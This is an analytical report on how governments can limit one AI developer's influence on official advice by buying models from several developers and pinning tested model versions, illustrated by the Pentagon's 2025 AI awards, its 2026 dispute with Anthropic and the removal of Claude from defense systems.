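# Multiple Suppliers and Fixed Model Versions as Hedges Against One AI Developer's Values

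## What a developer's values do to advice, and the two hedges

Government officials use large language models, programs that answer written prompts in ordinary prose, for planning, analysis and policy work. A few companies train the most capable models. Each company decides what its model will decline to do, how it handles contested subjects and which risks it treats as too great. An official who relies on a single model adopts some of those decisions along with its advice. A government can limit this effect in two ways. It can buy models from several companies, so that no one company's choices shape all the advice it receives. It can also keep using one tested version of a model until its own staff have checked the replacement.

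The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, encountered a mild form of the problem in 2025, when the general commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with its partners and the government to arrange access that suited the CDC's mission. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence in the record that the agency considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was dissatisfied with the remedy.

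Anthropic's published rules show how a disease agency could run into such a refusal, whatever the CDC's prompts were. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, tells the model to withhold anything that would give real help toward a biological weapon, even from a person who probably wants it for vaccine research, on the grounds that the risk of helping the occasional malicious user is too high. The rule is defensible for a product open to the public, but it suits a government epidemiologist badly. It could lead Claude to refuse a CDC request even if nobody at Anthropic had any opinion about the agency.

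Government lawyers drew a more worrying lesson from the case in litigation over the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a hearing that July, reports that when the Justice Department's lawyer raised the CDC, Lin objected that the agency had been using a commercial model with commercial restrictions. The lawyer answered that a guardrail had still blocked a permitted use, and that the Pentagon feared the same thing where the safety of soldiers and civilians was at stake. Lin's objection explains the refusals and leaves little reason to suspect bad intent. The practical problem remains, because an agency with only one model available has to wait while somebody arranges an exception.

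An official notices a refusal, but an answer that omits an option or lists the developer's preferred kind of option first looks like any other answer.

### How a company's choices reach an official

Training is the deepest of the four routes. It sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and these stay fixed once training ends. Developers write down the behavior they want and train the model toward it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document, with hard rules that no customer can override and defaults that a customer can. A customer can read such documents and override the defaults, but it cannot change the weights of a model it rents.

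The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's question. The developer, a reseller and the agency may each contribute to it, and each can change its part without changing the model's weights. An agency can see and edit its own instructions but may never see the others. OpenAI promises not to deliberately use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover the instructions a contractor writes when it puts OpenAI's model inside another product.

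Filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers, and some of them block what they catch. The commercial version of Claude has such filters. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov, the line of models Anthropic builds for national security customers, has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see and which cannot affect the model's behavior. A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether a filter or the weights produced it, but the fix depends on the cause. A supplier can loosen a filter without retraining the model, while changing the weights takes more training.

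A usage policy is a set of contract terms that govern what the customer may use the model for. The customer can read all of it and sometimes negotiate it. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allows the company to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy does not change the model's answers. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on Pentagon systems and no direct view of how the military used the model. A dispute over the terms can still leave the customer without the model.

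Officials sometimes confuse these routes. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complaining on television of a company's "policy preference that is baked into the model". His complaint is about the model's weights, so removing a clause from a contract would not address it. Reading the developer's published values is not enough to predict what a government model will do, either. Askell and colleagues say that their document covers Anthropic's general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully match its own document, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because models generalize in unintended ways.

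How much an agency can learn about a model depends on what it asks for. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to request at least the usage policy, the developer's summary documents on training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a channel for complaints about biased output. If the planned use warrants it, an agency may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, the results of bias tests and any changes a reseller has made. Agencies should generally not demand the model's weights. The memorandum is not binding for national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for them, so national security offices have the weakest claim to these disclosures even though they have the most at stake.

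Having a model's weights would help an agency less than it might expect, because the agency would still have to ask the model questions and study the answers to learn which way its advice leans. The government's lawyer told Lin that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check it against specifications but cannot do the same with a frontier model, and both developers and their critics agree with him on this.

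### Developers and suppliers

A model's developer is the company that trains it. A supplier is whoever sells access to it, which may be the developer, a cloud provider or a defense contractor. Vought notes that agencies commonly buy through resellers, software integrators and platform operators, and that sellers further removed from the developer generally have less information about the model. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025. Anthropic put Claude on Amazon's government marketplaces in 2024, as it announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government*.

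An agency that wants protection from a developer's values should count developers rather than contracts, because several suppliers can sell the same model. If it buys Claude from three resellers, each may add its own instructions and filters, but the underlying model has the same trained leanings. The agency also remains bound by the developer's terms, since Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to customers who come through cloud providers and authorized resellers. Buying three developers' models through a single cloud does provide three sets of leanings, but it leaves the agency exposed to that cloud's outages, filters and decisions about which models to offer. In February 2026, for example, the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, its shared AI platform for agencies, on the day President Trump ordered agencies to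 stop using them.

### Several developers

Buying from several developers protects against one company's leanings, its refusals, and the loss of its model. If one model refuses a request or becomes unavailable, the buyer can try another. Comparing the models' answers can reveal leanings, but only where the models differ. If two developers made the same choice or trained on the same mistaken material, their models will agree and both be wrong.

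In remarks that Fortune (2026) quoted, Michael said he saw the need for a backup supplier when he imagined the software going down, or a guardrail producing a refusal, in the next fight. He took the worry to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and by his account the Pentagon's leaders were startled that they might be so dependent on one provider "without another alternative". Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI model authorized for classified settings, even though the Pentagon had made awards to several developers in 2025. After an award, the company's model must still be put on the network where the work happens, and people there must learn to use it.

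This problem is called lock-in, dependence on a supplier that makes leaving slow or costly. It builds up through ordinary work as staff learn how one model behaves, engineers write software around it, and security offices approve only that model. A second developer's model is a poor hedge in an emergency if nobody has approved it or practiced using it.

### A fixed version

Version pinning guards against change over time by setting a system to call one named model version until the customer decides otherwise. A model version is a particular set of weights, usually with a date in its name. Suppliers also offer aliases, which are general names that they can redirect to a newer version at any time. A pin cannot last forever, because developers withdraw old models. Deprecation is the notice that a version will be withdrawn, and retirement is the date it stops working.

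In the California case, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that a deployed model cannot degrade or change on its own, and that the company cannot patch Claude like ordinary software but must train a new model to replace the old one completely. The weights therefore change only when a new model replaces the old one, and a customer who controls the replacement can test the new model first. On Pentagon systems, cloud providers and the department evaluate each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations.

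Developers intend some of the differences between model versions. Askell and colleagues expect to revise their document in important ways, and OpenAI usually writes its own to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. Parloff reported that the Justice Department's lawyer told Lin the Pentagon has to ask, with each new model, whether someone has slipped in a new guardrail. The court answered that the Pentagon controls when a new model goes into service. That addresses the worry about unexpected changes on systems where the customer has that control, but a customer who calls an alias on a commercial cloud has given that control to the supplier.

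Pinning a model version fixes only its weights. The system prompt and the filters around the model can still change at any time.

### A planning cell with one adviser, then two

Suppose a neighboring state closes a strait to shipping, and eight officers in a crisis-planning cell have until evening to give the defense minister a list of options. Their adviser (the language model together with its instructions and filters) comes from developer A through a cloud contractor. They describe the situation and ask for options, with the risks of each. The adviser returns five: a formal protest, sanctions, mediation by a third country, rerouted trade, and naval escorts for merchant ships. The list omits boarding the vessels that enforce the closure. Developer A trained its model to be slow to propose force, for reasons that make sense when the users are the general public. If the adviser had refused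 outright, the officers would have looked elsewhere, but the list they received looks complete.

The cell now gives the same brief, word for word, to a second model, from developer B. It returns six options, including boarding, and ranks mediation last. The officers still do not know which list is better, and developer B has leanings too, but they can see where the lists differ and spend the afternoon on that point. If they had bought developer A's model again through a different reseller, they would probably have seen much the same five options and taken the repetition for confirmation. The second model also lets the cell keep working if developer A's model refuses the question or is no longer available under the contract, provided that the officers already have the second model on their secure network.

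They can't learn from any of this whether developer A's advice today resembles its advice in the spring. In March the cell ran thirty past crises through the model, noted how rarely it proposed force, and warned the minister to allow for that. But the cell's software calls the model by an alias, and in June developer A pointed the alias at a new version. In July the new version ranks naval escorts last, though the old one ranked them second in the March exercises. An officer who remembers March may well conclude that escorts have become more dangerous, when only the model has changed. If the cell had pinned the March version, it would still be using a model whose habits it has on file, and could run the same thirty crises through the new version before switching.

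The March version leaves boarding off the list every time, and pinning that version preserves the omission. Comparing its answers with those of developer B's model reveals the omission, but if the cell reaches both models through aliases, both can change between one crisis and the next. To get both protections, the cell has to pin both versions, keep a copy of the instructions and filter settings for each, and track two retirement dates. When developer A gives notice in September that it will retire the March version, the officers have until the retirement date to run their thirty crises again.

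## The 2025 defense awards and the models users could reach

By mid-July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four AI developers. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the hub for AI projects across the armed services, made an award to OpenAI in June. On July 14 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which develops Grok). Each of the four awards had a ceiling of $200 million. Despite this diversification on paper, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal, offered only Google's Gemini until the last day of August 2026, and for much of that time classified work depended on Anthropic's Claude.

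### A ceiling is not spending

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, but the department obligated, or legally committed to spend, only $1,999,998 when it made the award. It remained free to commit nothing more. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reported that all four awards would total $800 million only if CDAO exercised every option, which it was not required to do.

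HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a procurement record for the OpenAI agreement, shows that by the end of March 2026 the department had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. Total obligations were still about $2 million. The available records for the other three awards date from August 2025. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, which covers Anthropic, shows the same announced value and first commitment as OpenAI's. So do HigherGov's records for Google and for AIQ Phase LLC, presumably the entity through which xAI took its award. The four first commitments total just under $8 million, or one percent of the ceilings. These records are a poor basis for saying that the Pentagon put $800 million into diversification, though they understate its use of AI, since it may well have spent more on these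 companies' models by other routes, such as payments to a cloud provider or a defense contractor.

All four awards are prototype "other transaction" agreements, a type of contract that falls outside the standard federal purchasing rules. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, explains that officials and the company negotiate from scratch whatever terms they think the project needs, which helps attract firms that find ordinary government contracts too burdensome. The prototype can be a proof of concept or a new military use for a commercial product. If it succeeds, and the company won the agreement in a competition, the department may give that company the follow-on production work without another competition.

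The auditors also found that these agreements can reduce oversight of a contractor's costs. The department obligated more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal 2024 but did not know how many of them had led to production. Spending can also fall well below an agreement's ceiling. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, later cut the program back, and had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

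Two of these features can affect a developer's influence. The right to skip a second competition favors whoever built the first prototype, so a buyer that wants a choice of developers later has good reason to pay for several prototypes now. Because the two sides write new terms for each agreement, a company can also propose its own restrictions. OpenAI announced in 2025 that every use under its award, whose stated purpose included warfighting, had to comply with its usage policies. *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that an OpenAI official said those policies prohibited using its technology to develop or use weapons.

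### What the agreements bought

The Pentagon said little publicly about the work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives much more detail, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained in 2026 through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes including logistics, intelligence and warfighting.

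They also agreed to exchange information. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Under its agreement, Google is to inform the department's AI strategy and describe how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The companies would also run forecasting sessions on the risks their next models might bring, to help the military avoid "strategic surprise".

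Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the last of these. She told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts had so far offered little evidence and had focused on dangers that suited the labs, such as an AI arms race. She also said that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and she would prefer the government to rely on independent assessment. The conflict is real, but the department would struggle to exclude the companies entirely, because developers know things about their unreleased models that outside assessors don't.

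Under these provisions, a company's staff advise officials on strategy, so its outlook can reach them without passing through a model. Having four companies helps somewhat, because rivals will correct one another about whose model is best. But all four gain if the military buys more frontier AI, and adding a fifth or sixth developer would do little to balance their advice on whether it should.

Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, which the government redacted. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated February 27, 2026, lets the company place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help staff use its system. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", whose text is entirely redacted. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it had for Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, which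 may include one.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a released version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables. It defines these as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The contract version does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

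OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the signed contract contained the phrase. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase is not in any active contract with the company.

The Intercept had reasons to think otherwise. It had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. In a separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case at first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said the document was not the final version and the right one would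 follow. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon supplied the full contract. The February 27 amendment has a section under the same heading, but its text is redacted.

The denials are specific and consistent with each other, and releasing a draft by mistake is a common clerical error. Publishing the signed page would settle the question. But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for such models. A department that can persuade a developer to supply a more compliant model has less need for a second developer to get past refusals.

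It would still need one for other purposes. A model trained to refuse less often may be no more likely to mention an option it tends to leave out, as the planning cell's adviser left out boarding. Khlaaf worried instead that minimal refusal probably means few or no safeguards. Evans responded to criticism of the wider deal by saying that OpenAI's tools still refuse uses that cross the company's published limits.

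### Contracts signed and models available

After an award, a company's model must still pass a security review for each kind of network. The Pentagon sorts these networks by Impact Level. Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive but unclassified information, IL6 covers secret information, and IL7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Staff who can use a model at IL5 may not have access to it at IL6.

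Tiron (2026), in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, also reported that Claude was the only model on the classified side until early 2026, but that claim needs some qualification. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted that Microsoft's cloud services built on OpenAI's models had won approval at the highest classification level months before OpenAI's own award. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) made the narrower claim that, among GenAI.mil's original partners, only Anthropic had models in the department's classified workflows, through the defense contractor Palantir. The accounts are consistent if the government had cleared OpenAI's models for classified use but nobody had yet built them into the tools officers used.

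The Pentagon made further deals in February 2026, as its talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported a similar deal for Grok. The Pentagon announced a larger group of deals on May 1. Press accounts differ on whether it covered seven companies or eight because Oracle joined a few hours after the morning release. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), that release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the official release from the War Department (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), now lists all eight.

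The eight companies offered fewer than eight separate sources of advice. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had complained of policy preferences built into a model, described the group on television as a mixture of open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. A cloud provider can host another company's model, which brings the same leanings with it. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth two months later that Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model to the public. The new list had twice as many companies as the 2025 awards, but it included only three of the four developers that had won those awards, leaving out Anthropic.

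The announcement also did not give anyone access to a model. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were still finalizing their contracts, and the department did not say when their models would be available. DefenseScoop could not determine which of the companies had full authorization to run on classified networks.

The same delay occurred on GenAI.mil, a portal open to the whole department, which launched with Gemini on December 9, 2025. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's arrival on February 9, 2026 (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), but in mid-June it was still expecting a debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's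 GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Staff got ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That was 203 days after OpenAI's announcement and more than fourteen months after its award.

Meanwhile, many people had come to rely on Gemini. The War Department counted 1.3 million users in the portal's first five months. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the number at almost 1.7 million at the start of July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, still put it at about 1.7 million, out of a workforce of some three million, when ChatGPT and Grok were added. Users do much of their paperwork with it, but they also use it for other work. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to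 War Department's AI System Options* lists planning and policy among the intended uses of the military's ChatGPT, alongside logistics and administration.

Some staff had a wider choice much earlier. In July 2025 CDAO was already offering many of the latest models to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense through an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage. A planner at a major headquarters could have compared several developers' answers in 2025, while most of the department did not have that choice on GenAI.mil until late summer 2026.

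| Date | Companies with agreements | Unclassified work | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Four | Several models for headquarters and command staff, through the Army workspace | Claude, through Palantir; OpenAI's models approved on Microsoft's cloud |
| December 2025 | The same four | Gemini for all staff, on GenAI.mil | Claude |
| May 2026 | Eight for classified networks, without Anthropic | Gemini on GenAI.mil | Claude, on its way out; no dates for the eight companies' models |
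| September 2026 | The same eight | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | ChatGPT and Grok on Palantir's Maven system; Claude nearly gone |

GenAI.mil remains an unclassified system. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said the department meant to extend the portal to IL6 and IL7 and add models there. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil had no API access, so a user's own software could not send it questions. Officers who wanted to run thirty past crises through all three models would have to paste each one into each model by hand, for a total of ninety entries. They could do that once, but would be unlikely to repeat it for every new version.

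### The case for several suppliers

Pentagon officials now describe buying from several companies as a principle, but in July 2025 CDAO gave other reasons for its awards. It said they would bring in American talent, broaden the department's experience with frontier AI and teach the companies about national security needs. Douglas Matty, who then headed the office, spoke of using commercial products to speed up adoption, in a statement that Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* also carried. Neither CDAO nor Matty mentioned the companies' values, refusals or usage terms, or the danger of depending on a single supplier, although the awards may have worked as a hedge against one developer's values.

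The continuity argument became prominent after the break with Anthropic. On the day of the May agreements, Michael said "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the War Department promised an architecture that would prevent "vendor lock" and keep the force flexible. Like Michael's worry about having no backup, the argument holds whatever causes the interruption. But the May announcement did not show that any of the eight had a replacement running and ready for staff to use.

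In September 2026 Michael gave a separate reason, which he said would apply even if there had been no dispute. He told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind the frontier and left the troops with something worse than the best available. He said the lead in the industry changes every month, perhaps every week. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, had made a similar argument to DefenseScoop in May. She said the models have different strengths and change very fast, so users should be able to choose among them.

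This is a good reason to keep several companies on contract, but it conflicts somewhat with the second hedge, which is to keep using a fixed version that has been tested. A buyer that wants the best model of the month will switch often, and each time it loses what its staff had learned about how the old model behaves. Keeping a tested version preserves that knowledge, but the buyer has to accept a somewhat older model. An agency can reconcile the two by testing new models quickly, though Michael's "every week" leaves very little time for it.

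The bargaining argument comes mainly from a critic. In her July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to a standard of "any lawful use". She concluded that the department, while talking publicly about vendor lock, appeared to be using the other suppliers to press Anthropic to give up its limits. Her evidence for the motive is secondhand, but in ordinary commerce a customer with alternatives can insist on better terms. That leverage benefits a government worried about one company's restrictions, but Warren regarded it as a danger because she wanted some of those restrictions to survive.

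Bargaining can also reduce variety. If the Pentagon uses each supplier as leverage to get the same contract terms from the next, and asks each for a model that seldom refuses, the suppliers will be alike in those respects. Their models might still differ in ways the Pentagon didn't bargain over, such as how readily they propose force.

The remaining argument concerns values, and on this officials talked mostly about which uses a developer would permit. Hegseth told lawmakers in March 2026, in the letter that Tiron reported, that restrictions on the use of Anthropic's products created national security risks. In May, Michael said "that one partner didn't really want to work with us" on the Pentagon's terms. His complaint about preferences built into the model came closer to the content of its answers, but neither he nor Hegseth proposed asking two developers' models the same question to see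 where their advice differed.

Kahn came closer to proposing that. She said access to several models not only guards against lock-in but also lets users compare responses directly and learn that the systems do not all work alike. Her concern was automation bias, people's tendency to delegate too much to machines. An officer who has seen two capable models disagree is less likely to trust either without question. Khlaaf's objection would still apply. She worries that private companies are making decisions in warfare that belong to states, including what guardrails to place on a military's use of AI, and private companies would still make those decisions if the military used several suppliers.

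Hedging against a developer's values also takes more work from users than keeping a backup or encouraging competition. A spare model can sit idle until the main one fails, and a rival bid can strengthen the Pentagon's bargaining position even if nobody uses the rival's software. To expose a leaning, somebody has to put the same question to both models and compare the answers. If one office uses only ChatGPT and the office next door uses only Grok, the department has two developers, but each office still gets answers from only one developer's model.

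In September, Michael compared the new models on user preference and speed. He said that Maven's users liked recent versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster than either. Two months earlier, Warren had asked Hegseth what testing the department does to compare the accuracy and soundness of different providers' models on a given task, and how it decides which one to use.

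## Replacing a supplier: the removal of Claude from defense systems

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, whose terms it would not accept. Any customer that buys from several AI developers as a hedge is counting on being able to do the same. The switch took about seven months, and the Pentagon had advantages other customers may lack: three other developers already had agreements with it, Anthropic had offered to help with the move, and the military used Claude mainly as a chatbot.

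### The two limits and the "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic sold Claude to the military under a looser usage policy than the one for its commercial customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, by January 2026, this policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack hold, and launch the strike on its own. The department did not at first regard these limits as a security risk. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

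The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the department's demand a general rule in an AI strategy, directing officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. Under such a provision, the developer gives up the right to add its own limits to those the law places on the customer's use of a model.

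Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in a series of emails to Emil Michael, the department's negotiator. Some of his reasons were about reliability. Anthropic had concluded from its testing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare dependably, and that a surveillance system built on Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A customer can answer these objections by running its own tests and accepting the risk.

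His other reasons were harder to address by testing. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules. Suppose an analyst may lawfully read any of a million scattered records, but needs a day to assemble one person's records into a profile. No law had to forbid profiling the whole population, because no agency had the staff to do it. With a model, an agency could do it without more staff, and "any lawful use" would permit it unless the law changed. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The Pentagon therefore had to deal with the company's view of what governments should do, as well as its product's defects.

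Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude its products from defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it, and Judge Rita Lin later counted this against the government.

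Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

### Seven months to leave

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth signed his determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it by email on March 4. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most.

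The Pentagon did not have a replacement ready. On March 17, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then supporting US operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The government technology site MeriTalk reported that by June, Michael put the transition at about two thirds complete. On September 10 he told Vincent and other reporters that it was about 90 percent complete, that all the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

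The Pentagon seems to have stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried a BBC report, announced the change in early October.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the removal order | State of the move |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 0 | Removal ordered within 180 days |
| March 17 | 11 | More than a month before the move off Claude could start |
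| June | 87 to 116 | About two thirds complete |
| September 10 | 188 | About 90 percent complete; Maven finished earlier |
| Early October | About 213 | Pentagon no longer using Anthropic's tools |

The 180 days, counted from March 6, ended on September 2, so the department missed that deadline. MeriTalk gives a later deadline of September 29 for military offices and contractors, which the department may well have met. The percentages deserve some caution because they come from the official who led the talks with Anthropic. He had a strong reason to make leaving look easy, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or workload. If he counted the same way both times, the first two thirds took at most four months and the next quarter took two or three more. This is plausible because one contractor could move Maven's users together, while the remaining uses were probably small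 and scattered across many offices.

The exit was also less disruptive than the wartime failure Michael had feared, because Claude kept running while its replacements arrived. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts Anthropic's complaint that the department had called it a risk, with immediate effect, and forbidden other contractors to use it, yet still required it to supply Claude for up to six months. Whatever its effect on the government's legal case, continuing the supply made operational sense. If the supply had stopped on the day of Trump's order, officers in a live operation would, by Stanley's estimate, have waited well over a month for a substitute, despite awards to three other developers seven months earlier.

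Amodei had repeatedly offered to help take Claude off the department's systems if it wanted a different vendor. An agency that leaves a developer on worse terms, or because the developer has gone out of business, can't count on such an offer.

### What has to be rebuilt

Palantir hosted Claude on secure networks, and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to the company who called it "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". If that is right, installing another model is quick, and nearly all of the seven months went on the work around it.

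Some of that is software, because a program that calls a model sends its request and needs the answer in a fixed form. If the new model labels a field differently, or adds a sentence of commentary before the data, the program may fail. Engineers can guard against this with software that translates between their tools and whichever model they use. Hegseth's January strategy similarly called for systems with replaceable components. This is sound engineering and makes the swap itself easy, but it does not reduce most of the other work of replacing a supplier.

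Prompts are a less visible problem. Staff write standing instructions to suit the model they have, and a line added because the old model was long-winded may make the new one leave out things the reader needs. The answers get a little worse but nothing crashes, and it can take weeks to trace the problem to that line.

Agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out many steps, are even harder to move to a new model, because an early mistake affects every later step. The Pentagon largely avoided this problem. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who favors giving users several models, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. Claude ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

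The next change of supplier may be harder. In September an official complained to Vincent of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. Working at home with a personal subscription to Claude, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the missing features rather than the models on offer. Users reasonably want these features, but the department will have to rebuild each one it adds when it next changes developers.

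A replacement must also pass security review before it can be used on a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. ChatGPT's slow arrival on GenAI.mil supports her account. But a customer can have a second developer's model approved while the first is still working well, so that the delay comes before a replacement is needed.

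No architecture can replace staff's experience with a particular model. People who have used one model for months know which prompts it handles badly and which answers need checking. Kahn worried that during the change they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, and would trust the new model too much. The heaviest users had the most to lose because they had built the most elaborate routines. The crisis-planning cell, which had warned its minister to allow for developer A's bias against proposing force, would face the same problem. If the officers switch to developer B and keep making that allowance, they will be correcting for a bias the new model may not have, and their advice could be more warlike than either model's.

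Some companies said they were better placed to replace Claude. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, called the designation an unprecedented move that could force other contractors to drop Claude. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, responded that it did not depend on any single supplier of models. That claim was easy to make, and it does not show how quickly Lockheed's engineers could have switched. Using more than one supplier is still the right approach, because a company that regularly uses two models can develop the interfaces, approvals and habits for the second one gradually in quiet times, whereas the Pentagon had to do so all at once during a war.

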